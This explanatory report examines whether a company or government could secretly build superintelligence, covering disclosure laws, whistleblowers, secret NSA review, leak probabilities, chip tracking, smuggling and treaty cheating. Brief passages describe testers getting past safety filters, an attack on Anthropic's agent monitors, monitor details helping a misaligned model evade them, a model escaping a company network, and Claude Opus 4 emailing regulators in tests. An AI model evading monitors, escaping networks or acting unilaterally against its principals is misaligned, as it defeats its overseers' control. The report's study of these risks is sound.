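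The most serious gap is that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel", as Kwon and Casper put it. When a product goes on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. A regulator who reads the news will learn where to look. An internal model produces none of these clues. The 2025 federal bill would give officials broad powers to demand documents, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Before the summer of 2026, probably no state official would have thought to ask for test results on breaking encryption, and the federal government found out because the companies volunteered the information.

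If a rule requires developers to report without being asked, the government can learn about unreleased models it didn't know to ask about. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and about how they protected the weights, whether or not they planned a release. The Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

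Compute thresholds also go out of date. If efficiency triples every year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, far below California's threshold. On-site inspections would go out of date less easily. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

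### Employees who speak up

An employee who knows about a hidden model can tell a regulator what to ask for. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

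California's AI whistleblower law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the model but had no safety role would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of lawbreaking, and building an extraordinarily capable model without announcing it is usually legal. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although the state's labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

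Contracts can keep people quiet too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and the company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Classification would be a bigger obstacle, because an employee who described federally classified work on a model to a state official could be risking prison.

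### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps it calls for:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model.
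2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers models in training, so it applies to systems the public has never heard of. But the reports go only to the company's board. A company could follow all four steps and build a superintelligence without telling any government official.

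The accord creates no legal duties, but it says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. They also report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. An executive order on the term "super intelligence", issued the same day, did nothing to make companies disclose more.

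Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and consult groups ranging from power companies to religious organizations. Trump didn't announce any power to inspect models. Clayton's job as intelligence director may matter more here, because it includes overseeing the NSA.

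### A secret review

Before the accord, an executive order had already asked companies to show the government powerful new models ahead of release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing them by the order's deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. By then, members of Congress had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White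 House works with firms*, 2026).

VandeHei's December article on the encryption findings also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than is publicly known and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA has denied slowing AI, and neither the agency nor VandeHei identifies the models. If VandeHei is right, the government causes some of the delays between a model's completion and its release, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

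Some of this secrecy is useful. The NSA could never publish some of what it knows about foreign hackers and its own code-breaking, so it can use that knowledge to judge a model only in private. Companies are more likely to admit a weakness if competitors won't read about it. Keeping the test questions secret also stops developers from training models to pass them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart private access to unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

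The drawbacks come from having no one to check the reviewers. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Amodei has been unpopular with many of Trump's supporters, and if the administration held back an Anthropic model while approving a similar one from a friendlier company, nobody outside could show whether the decision was political. Congress can't judge whether the NSA has enough staff for the job or too much power. Other countries, whose banks and hospitals run the same software, depend on Washington to warn them.

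The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the flaw is more useful for spying if nobody repairs it. The government has a published process for deciding when to disclose flaws that it finds itself, but it is unclear whether this process covers flaws found by a company's unreleased model.

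The government could publish more without revealing anything sensitive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, keeps the details of its cases confidential but publishes yearly figures on how many it has reviewed and how they ended. Similar figures for AI models would show whether the review was a formality or a real barrier. But if developers show the government only the models they plan to release, the figures would still leave out the ones they never intended to release.

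### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have recently given outsiders internal access. One is Anthropic, which announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

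OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two build tools for studying the inner workings of models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements come closest so far to solving the circular problem. Someone who works in the building may overhear a conversation about a model that no official report mentions, then ask to see it. Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier example of what access can achieve. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

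The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' powers, though. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank and see its records, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. At OpenAI, a secret project could fall outside the scope that the assessors agreed to. The publication rules also matter most when a company is building superintelligence in secret. The company might well regard the existence of its best model as confidential, and a two-month delay could stop the assessors from publishing a warning until it was too late to be useful.

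### What a useful report would contain

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal models, so Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a list of questions in four categories. They count a model as internal if it does important work on the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too.

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models are related to the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research and programming, where their abilities go well beyond those of public models, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
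- **Usage:** what the models do, whether they typically run for seconds or days without human guidance, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training software a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and how the models do in tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves badly.

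Developers would update the test scores after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. Answers to these questions would let a regulator spot a sudden change, which a general risk summary would not. If the typical unsupervised run went from an hour to a week while the share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 90 percent to 10 percent, the company would be well on the way to automating its research, even if it still described the risk as low.

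The usual objection is that such reports would help competitors and thieves. Charnock and colleagues accept much of this. A change in how a company uses its chips could reveal its strategy or an unannounced training run, and competitors might respond by automating their own research faster. Details of a monitoring system would help an intruder avoid it, and would also help a misaligned model, which might find a published description in its training data.

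Charnock and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get short summaries, some of them after a delay, while regulators and trusted assessors would get the rest through secure channels. Companies already publish some of this information when it suits them. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and that it had used the model widely in-house late in its development. Charnock and colleagues admit that no arrangement can protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator finds something alarming.

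Even if the reports were confidential, an office that held them for every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies, and a state emergency agency is unlikely to be as hard to break into as the NSA. But the reports needn't contain weights or training methods. The most important thing to report is whether the company has a model far more capable than anything it sells, and that would take only a sentence.

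## Could a company keep such a system secret?

A company could leave such a system out of its reports, but some of its own people would still know about it, and any of them could tell a friend, a competitor or a reporter. The company's chances of keeping the secret depend mostly on how many people know and how long they have to stay quiet.

Everyone knows that the leading developers are trying to build stronger models, but one of them could hide a result, such as a model that has taken over most of its research and is improving fast. The executives, the researchers directing the model, the engineers keeping it running and the security staff would have to know. In a tightly held project, that could plausibly be two hundred people. If the company let all its staff use the model, thousands would know. OpenAI said nothing publicly about GPT-4 for about seven months, and an intelligence explosion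 might take no longer.

### A few people and many machines

A big engineering project normally needs a big staff, and any member could leak its secrets. Once an AI model can do an engineer's job, a small team of senior researchers could direct thousands of copies of it instead. The copies don't talk to friends or move to other companies, and their developer can read everything they write and delete their record of a task when it is finished. Some dictatorships would probably like to monitor their weapons scientists this closely, but people do poor work under constant surveillance.

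The secret would also only need to last a few months. By then most of the data centres would already exist, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research.

All this makes a secret intelligence explosion possible, not likely. One objection is that a developer may need customers to show it what its models get wrong. But it could keep selling weaker models and learn from those, and computers can check the results of much AI research without customers. Another objection is that competitors at about the same stage would stop any one company from getting far ahead. That might reduce what each company gains, but three companies could each hide an intelligence explosion at the same time. The public would still be unaware, although a leak would be more likely with three sets of employees.

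Foreign spies would probably find out about the system, as Kokotajlo expects. That gives the company's own government less reason to want secrecy, although the spies wouldn't tell the public.

The AI workers might also reveal the secret. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in made-up situations where the people it worked for were committing serious fraud, and the model sometimes e-mailed regulators or the press. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one would reveal the secret in a certain situation, thousands of others probably would too. A misaligned model that broke out of the company's network could expose the project by accident.

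Even if an employee spoke up, people might not believe the claim. Enthusiasts have announced superhuman AI so often that one more anonymous post would sound like hype. Outsiders would want evidence they could check, such as a mathematical proof too difficult for any public model to have found. The whistleblower laws described earlier protect only some of the people who could provide such evidence.

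### How long do secrets last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. The aim was to show that a hoax such as a faked Moon landing would have come out long ago, but the model applies to any secret that a single leak would destroy. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a year, the probability that it is out after *t* years is

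*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)).

The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats the second value as the average number of leaks per year, and the exponential converts it into the probability of a leak over the whole period.

That formula works if *N* stays the same. For a group that shrinks, the paper originally multiplied the latest leak rate by all the time that had passed. The chance that the secret was already out therefore seemed to fall as the conspirators died, which makes no sense. Five weeks later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced this with a formula that adds up the rate over time:

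*L* = 1 − exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*(*u*)</sup>) d*u*).

For a constant group the two versions give the same answer.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the NSA's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI. In each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time the secret came out. The NSA programme had run for about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about it, which gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million.

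With 5,000 people, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is then about 0.9798. The leak rate is 0.0202 a year, and *L* is 1 − exp(−0.0202), or 2.0 percent. The table also includes the FBI case, for which Grimes counted 500 people over six years and got a rate of 245 in a million.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year, NSA rate | Chance of exposure in one year, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
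| 200 | 0.08% | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 129,000 | 34% | 63% |

Grimes calls the lower rate an extreme lower bound because very few NSA staff could have known about the whole programme. If 500 had known, the NSA's rate would equal the FBI's.

The 63 percent comes from a flaw in the formula, which caps the leak rate at one a year however many people know. It would give 63 percent for a million people too. For 129,000 people, a more natural formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>, makes exposure practically certain at the FBI rate and gives 41 percent instead of 34 at the NSA rate. For 200 people it makes almost no difference. Little Atoms, a British magazine, reported that several statisticians thought the original mathematics was wrong. It also questioned the assumption that a person's chance of leaking stays the same for years, since some secrets matter less as they get older.

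All three cases are also secrets that somebody exposed, since nobody can count the ones that are still hidden. That could make the estimated rate too high. Grimes admits this but thinks that overcounting the people involved lowers the estimate by more.

### Why AI companies leak so much

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources talked to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. If 24 of them were employees, the two companies had a combined staff of 20,000, and nobody else talked to a reporter all year, the leak rate would still be 1,200 in a million, about 300 times the NSA figure.

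AI companies have a harder time keeping secrets than intelligence agencies do, partly because the penalties for leaking are milder. An NSA analyst who leaks may go to prison, while an AI researcher is more likely to lose a job and perhaps some shares, and could soon find work elsewhere. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers move between companies and take what they know with them. Many have friends or partners at other AI companies. Some went into the field because they were worried about it and think the public has a right to know what is happening. Companies may also let good news slip out because it attracts investors and recruits.

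However, most leaks reveal only part of the secret. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q*. That work led to o1, which the company previewed ten months later. Until then, outsiders knew the project's name and had many theories about what it was. Grimes's model counts only leaks that expose everything, so the rate of 1,200 in a million is probably too high for a secret of that kind.

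Even at that rate, a small team could keep a secret for a while. The formula gives a secret known to 200 people about a 10 percent chance of exposure in six months. If 5,000 people knew, a leak within a year would be almost certain. A company with an AI workforce could hide an intelligence explosion for the months that matter if very few humans knew. Restricting knowledge to so few people would be a big change for developers whose staff are used to trying out the latest model.

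### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and cost roughly $2 billion. About two thirds of the workers were in construction, and most of the others had no idea what their factories were making. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. The real numbers were probably higher, because the scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, discussed the work freely among themselves.

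The War Department hid the cost of the atomic bomb project in its general budget. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was looking for waste in war contracts, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. Stimson told a few leaders of the House about the bomb in February 1944 and a few leaders of the Senate that June, but most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Truman got a full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president.

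The public knew even less, partly because government censors had asked editors not to mention atomic research. Small leaks were still common. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk, and in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about a mysterious city in New Mexico run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The article reported several rumours about the work there, but the secret survived.

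Soviet intelligence learned about British work on an atomic bomb from a spy in London by the autumn of 1941. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a weapon. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

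A project can leak badly to foreign spies and still be secret at home, because spies have no reason to expose a source they are using. A company would find it harder to keep the secret from its own public, since it can't censor newspapers or appeal to wartime patriotism. But AI companies already publish much less of their best research than they used to, so their silence would reveal less than the physicists' silence did in 1942.

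### What secrecy costs

A company that withholds a model loses sales to its competitors, but releasing it risks letting them copy it. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers raised the danger of abilities spreading, separately from ordinary competition. They worried that others would reverse-engineer the model or use it irresponsibly. The better a model is at AI research, the more a copy is worth to a competitor, so the case for withholding gets stronger as models improve.

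Participants in seven of the interviews raised a different problem, that the government might step in to stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. A research scientist at a frontier developer said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." A company that feared this would have another reason to keep the model secret.

Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, but $10 billion to $100 billion is a reasonable guess. Private investors have funded projects of that size before. Three oil companies spent about $54 billion on Gorgon, a gas project in Australia, though they knew roughly what the gas would be worth. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, when it already had hundreds of millions of users. A company without a public product would have to tell investors privately why they should invest, so more people would know the secret.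 It could instead fund itself by selling weaker models or using its best one to trade shares, but unusually large profits would also attract attention.

Secrecy would be even harder for publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, because American law forbids them to mislead investors about anything material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A model that could do most of the company's research would certainly qualify, and insiders who knew about it couldn't legally trade the company's shares.

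US law doesn't require listed companies to announce every important fact as soon as they know it. They have to file quarterly and annual reports, and they have four business days to report certain events, such as a bankruptcy. Finishing a new model isn't one of those events. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that saying nothing doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something else the company has said misleading. So a listed company could stay silent about its best model for some time, but it couldn't tell investors that the model on sale was the best it had. Unlisted companies don't file these public reports, but they also may not deceive the people who buy their shares.

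### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has said openly that it doesn't intend to sell anything before it builds a superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to Hetzner (2024), the founders said that safe superintelligence was their mission, their name and their whole product plan. The Decoder describes the strategy as a "straight shot" that avoids rushing out products. SSI has fewer chips than the big companies, but it can use them all for research because it has no customers to serve.

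Investors have funded this. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists a first round of $1 billion in September 2024 and a $2 billion round in April 2025 that valued SSI at $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that year. SSI turned it down, but Gross left to join Meta.

In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and said that access to its newest systems would let SSI increase its compute tenfold, which SSI expects to take a year. SSI wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026). The companies didn't disclose the amount, but FutureSearch estimates it at $5 billion, which would bring the total investment in SSI to about $8 billion.

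A month later Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that its first model was days away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported rumours that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model and that it could keep learning after training. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for signs of a product. By 25 November, after nearly two and a half years of work and with about 50 employees, SSI had released no model or other product and published no papers. FutureSearch gives SSI a 3 percent chance of showing anything before the end of the year, and a 40 percent chance of showing nothing before the end of 2028.

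SSI keeps its results secret, but it isn't a covert project, because its aim, founders and main backers are publicly known. Its funding weakens the objection that investors won't pay for a company that stays silent, but $8 billion is much less than the biggest developers spend, and its backers may lose patience. Sutskever has also softened the plan a little, conceding that SSI may have to release its work gradually so that society can see how powerful AI is.

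The lack of leaks from SSI is weak evidence about what it has built. Even if its staff were as talkative as the two dozen sources imply, Grimes's formula would give 50 people an 87 percent chance of keeping a secret for 29 months.

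## Could a state hide the chips, power and people it would need?

A state can keep secrets in ways that a company can't. It can classify the work, imprison people who leak, and fund it all from a budget that few legislators see. But foreign intelligence services watch rival states closely, and even a government needs thousands of specialised chips, and enough electricity to run them, to train a frontier model.

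For now, a state wouldn't have to hide the chips, because it could do secret work in a data centre that everyone knows about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". A state would have to hide the hardware only if governments agreed to limit AI and let inspectors into their declared data centres. Until then, foreign analysts may learn how much compute a rival has, but they need spies to learn what it is used for.

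### How likely is a government project?

Private companies lead in AI today, but governments have often taken charge of technologies that mattered to their armies. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that the US government would do the same with AI. They considered the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, so that a team using it would do ten weeks' work in one, and assumed that it would appear in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

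On average, the participants gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance of getting there first. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories led by the government (14 percent), followed by a single private contractor (9 percent). They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and a company nationalised midway through the project, and 3 percent to legal compulsion.

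The participants estimated a 46 percent chance that, if a government-led project came first, it would be controlled by the armed forces or an intelligence agency, the parts of government most used to keeping secrets. Multiplying this by their estimate of the chance that a government-led project comes first gives about a 16 percent chance that one of these bodies would control the first such system.

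The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and talking to each other barely changed their minds. The historical examples were inconclusive too. Among the 35 American innovations that the organisers supplied, the government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the advances in AI. The definition leaves out a government that takes over a model after a company has finished it, so the chance that the government ends up holding such a system is higher than 34 percent. Participants saw China's military and technological threat as a reason the American government might start a project, but the organisers didn't ask them how likely a Chinese government project was.

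### From the factory to the data centre

AI chips are easiest to count where they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too big and complicated. But China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and manufacturer, SMIC. Their chips are harder for foreigners to count, since American officials can't ask Huawei for its sales figures as they can with Nvidia.

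Sales records show where chips went. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have investigators compare manufacturers' records with what owners declare. It argues that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier.

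Epoch AI has tried to trace the world's frontier AI chips using public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had found the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of the total. But it was looking only for large sites, and an intelligence agency with informants and better satellites would presumably find more.

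Electricity use makes large sites hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add nearly as much again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 of them draw 120 to 130 megawatts, which requires a substation and high-voltage lines visible even in public satellite images.

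Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is easy to see from above. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and compares images taken over time to see when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Planning documents often give the address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company announcements aren't reliable enough by themselves.

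The biggest data centres have become much easier to spot. In mid-2024 the leading ones each had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected the most powerful one of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, to have the equivalent of 1.4 million. Projects of this size need thousands of construction workers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives this as one reason they are hard to keep secret.

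Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch said its database was missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. Finding a building also doesn't prove that it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023, when more than 80 percent of data centre power went to ordinary computing.

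People leave traces too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. An intelligence service could keep a list of them and notice if a few hundred changed jobs and stopped publishing, much as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that physicists had stopped publishing on fission. This method will become less effective as AI systems take over the research. Scher thinks AI research is already harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much space.

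### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best test so far of how well one state can count another's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly what xAI had at the time.

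Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and press investigations about chips that left the legal supply chain. Two cases account for most of these chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. With the smaller cases, the allegations come to nearly 300,000 H100e.

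Epoch then adjusted for two opposite errors. Some of the alleged smuggling may not have happened, or the chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling has gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how much. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The choice matters enormously. Suppose that 150,000 H100e from the known cases really did reach China. The total would then be

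150,000 / 0.8 ≈ 190,000 if investigators catch 80 percent,

150,000 / 0.25 = 600,000 if they catch a quarter, and

150,000 / 0.1 = 1.5 million if they catch a tenth.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Using reporters' interviews, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who deal directly with the smugglers. Both factors are very uncertain. For 2024, the number of dealers could be from 38 to 150, and the number of chips sold per dealer from about 200 to 12,000.

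The market estimate was 700,000 H100e and the estimate from known cases was 530,000. Their agreement is encouraging, but the two methods share some cases and rely on similar guesses. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier produced somewhat lower estimates with overlapping ranges, but Epoch and ChinaTalk both drew on the think tank's work.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It further found that the ultimate owners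 of Megaspeed, a company that had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, may have ties to China.

At about $25,000 per H100, the 50 shipments would contain about 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips the documents named explicitly. Public records can evidently prove that smuggling happens without showing how much of it there is.

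All this makes China's total hard to estimate. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, a range nearly as big as Colossus 2. An American analyst could therefore overlook enough compute for a frontier project, or believe in a project that doesn't exist. If the United States were relying on the threat of sabotage (MAIM), either mistake could be very dangerous.

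But smuggling chips is different from running a secret government project. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, including an electrical-appliance company that placed a $120 million order, and one dealer told reporters that customers typically wanted 200 or 300 at a time. Even the Chinese state might not know where they all are. Epoch also left out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, a practice that was generally legal when it wrote. A state that could rent compute abroad would have less need to smuggle chips, although the foreign owner might notice what it was doing.

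### Cheating on an agreement

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree on "Plan A", under which AI development continues slowly, in data centres that both countries inspect. The group assumed that China began diverting compute a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. With 80 percent confidence, it estimated that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

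Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

Even a small share would be a lot of hardware. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, some nine times the total at the end of 2025. The estimated range then runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the group's median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. In the branch of the story where China cheats, it hides about 500,000:

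500,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.25 percent.

A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would be big by 2026 standards. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 17 times the threshold in California's law. But about half of the world's compute in the scenario goes to AI research, so the open projects would have 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden one.

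How far behind that would leave the hidden project depends on how much research speed depends on compute. As a rough illustration, suppose that speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *b*. The hidden project would then take

200<sup>*b*</sup> years

to do what the open projects could do in one year at full speed. If *b* is 1, so that doubling the compute doubles the speed, it needs 200 years. If *b* is ½ it needs 14 years, and if *b* is ¼ it needs less than four. The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate and gives the hidden project more than a decade. But researchers still disagree about how badly a shortage of chips would hold back automated AI research, and a project with brilliant AI researchers and few chips is just where that disagreement matters most.

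Plan A is meant to widen the gap. A hidden project can copy a published algorithm, but it can't copy chips. The two governments therefore slow research on algorithms and let most progress come from adding chips to the inspected data centres. The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, so China wouldn't find it worthwhile.

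A reader of the group's newsletter objected that China might cheat anyway, because slowing America down would be a gain in itself. China could sign the agreement, keep a secret project going and come out ahead even if the project failed. That incentive makes an attempt more likely, but it doesn't improve the project's chance of success. The reader also didn't account for what China would lose if the United States found out and resumed the race from a stronger position.

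Other critics have asked why the hidden project would be so slow. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 without a deal, so the leading companies are already close to it when the pause begins. If most of what remained was a few clever ideas, the hidden project might find them with far less compute than the model assumes. Kokotajlo's colleagues reply that compute drives most progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. The critics therefore think *b* in the formula above is lower than the group does.

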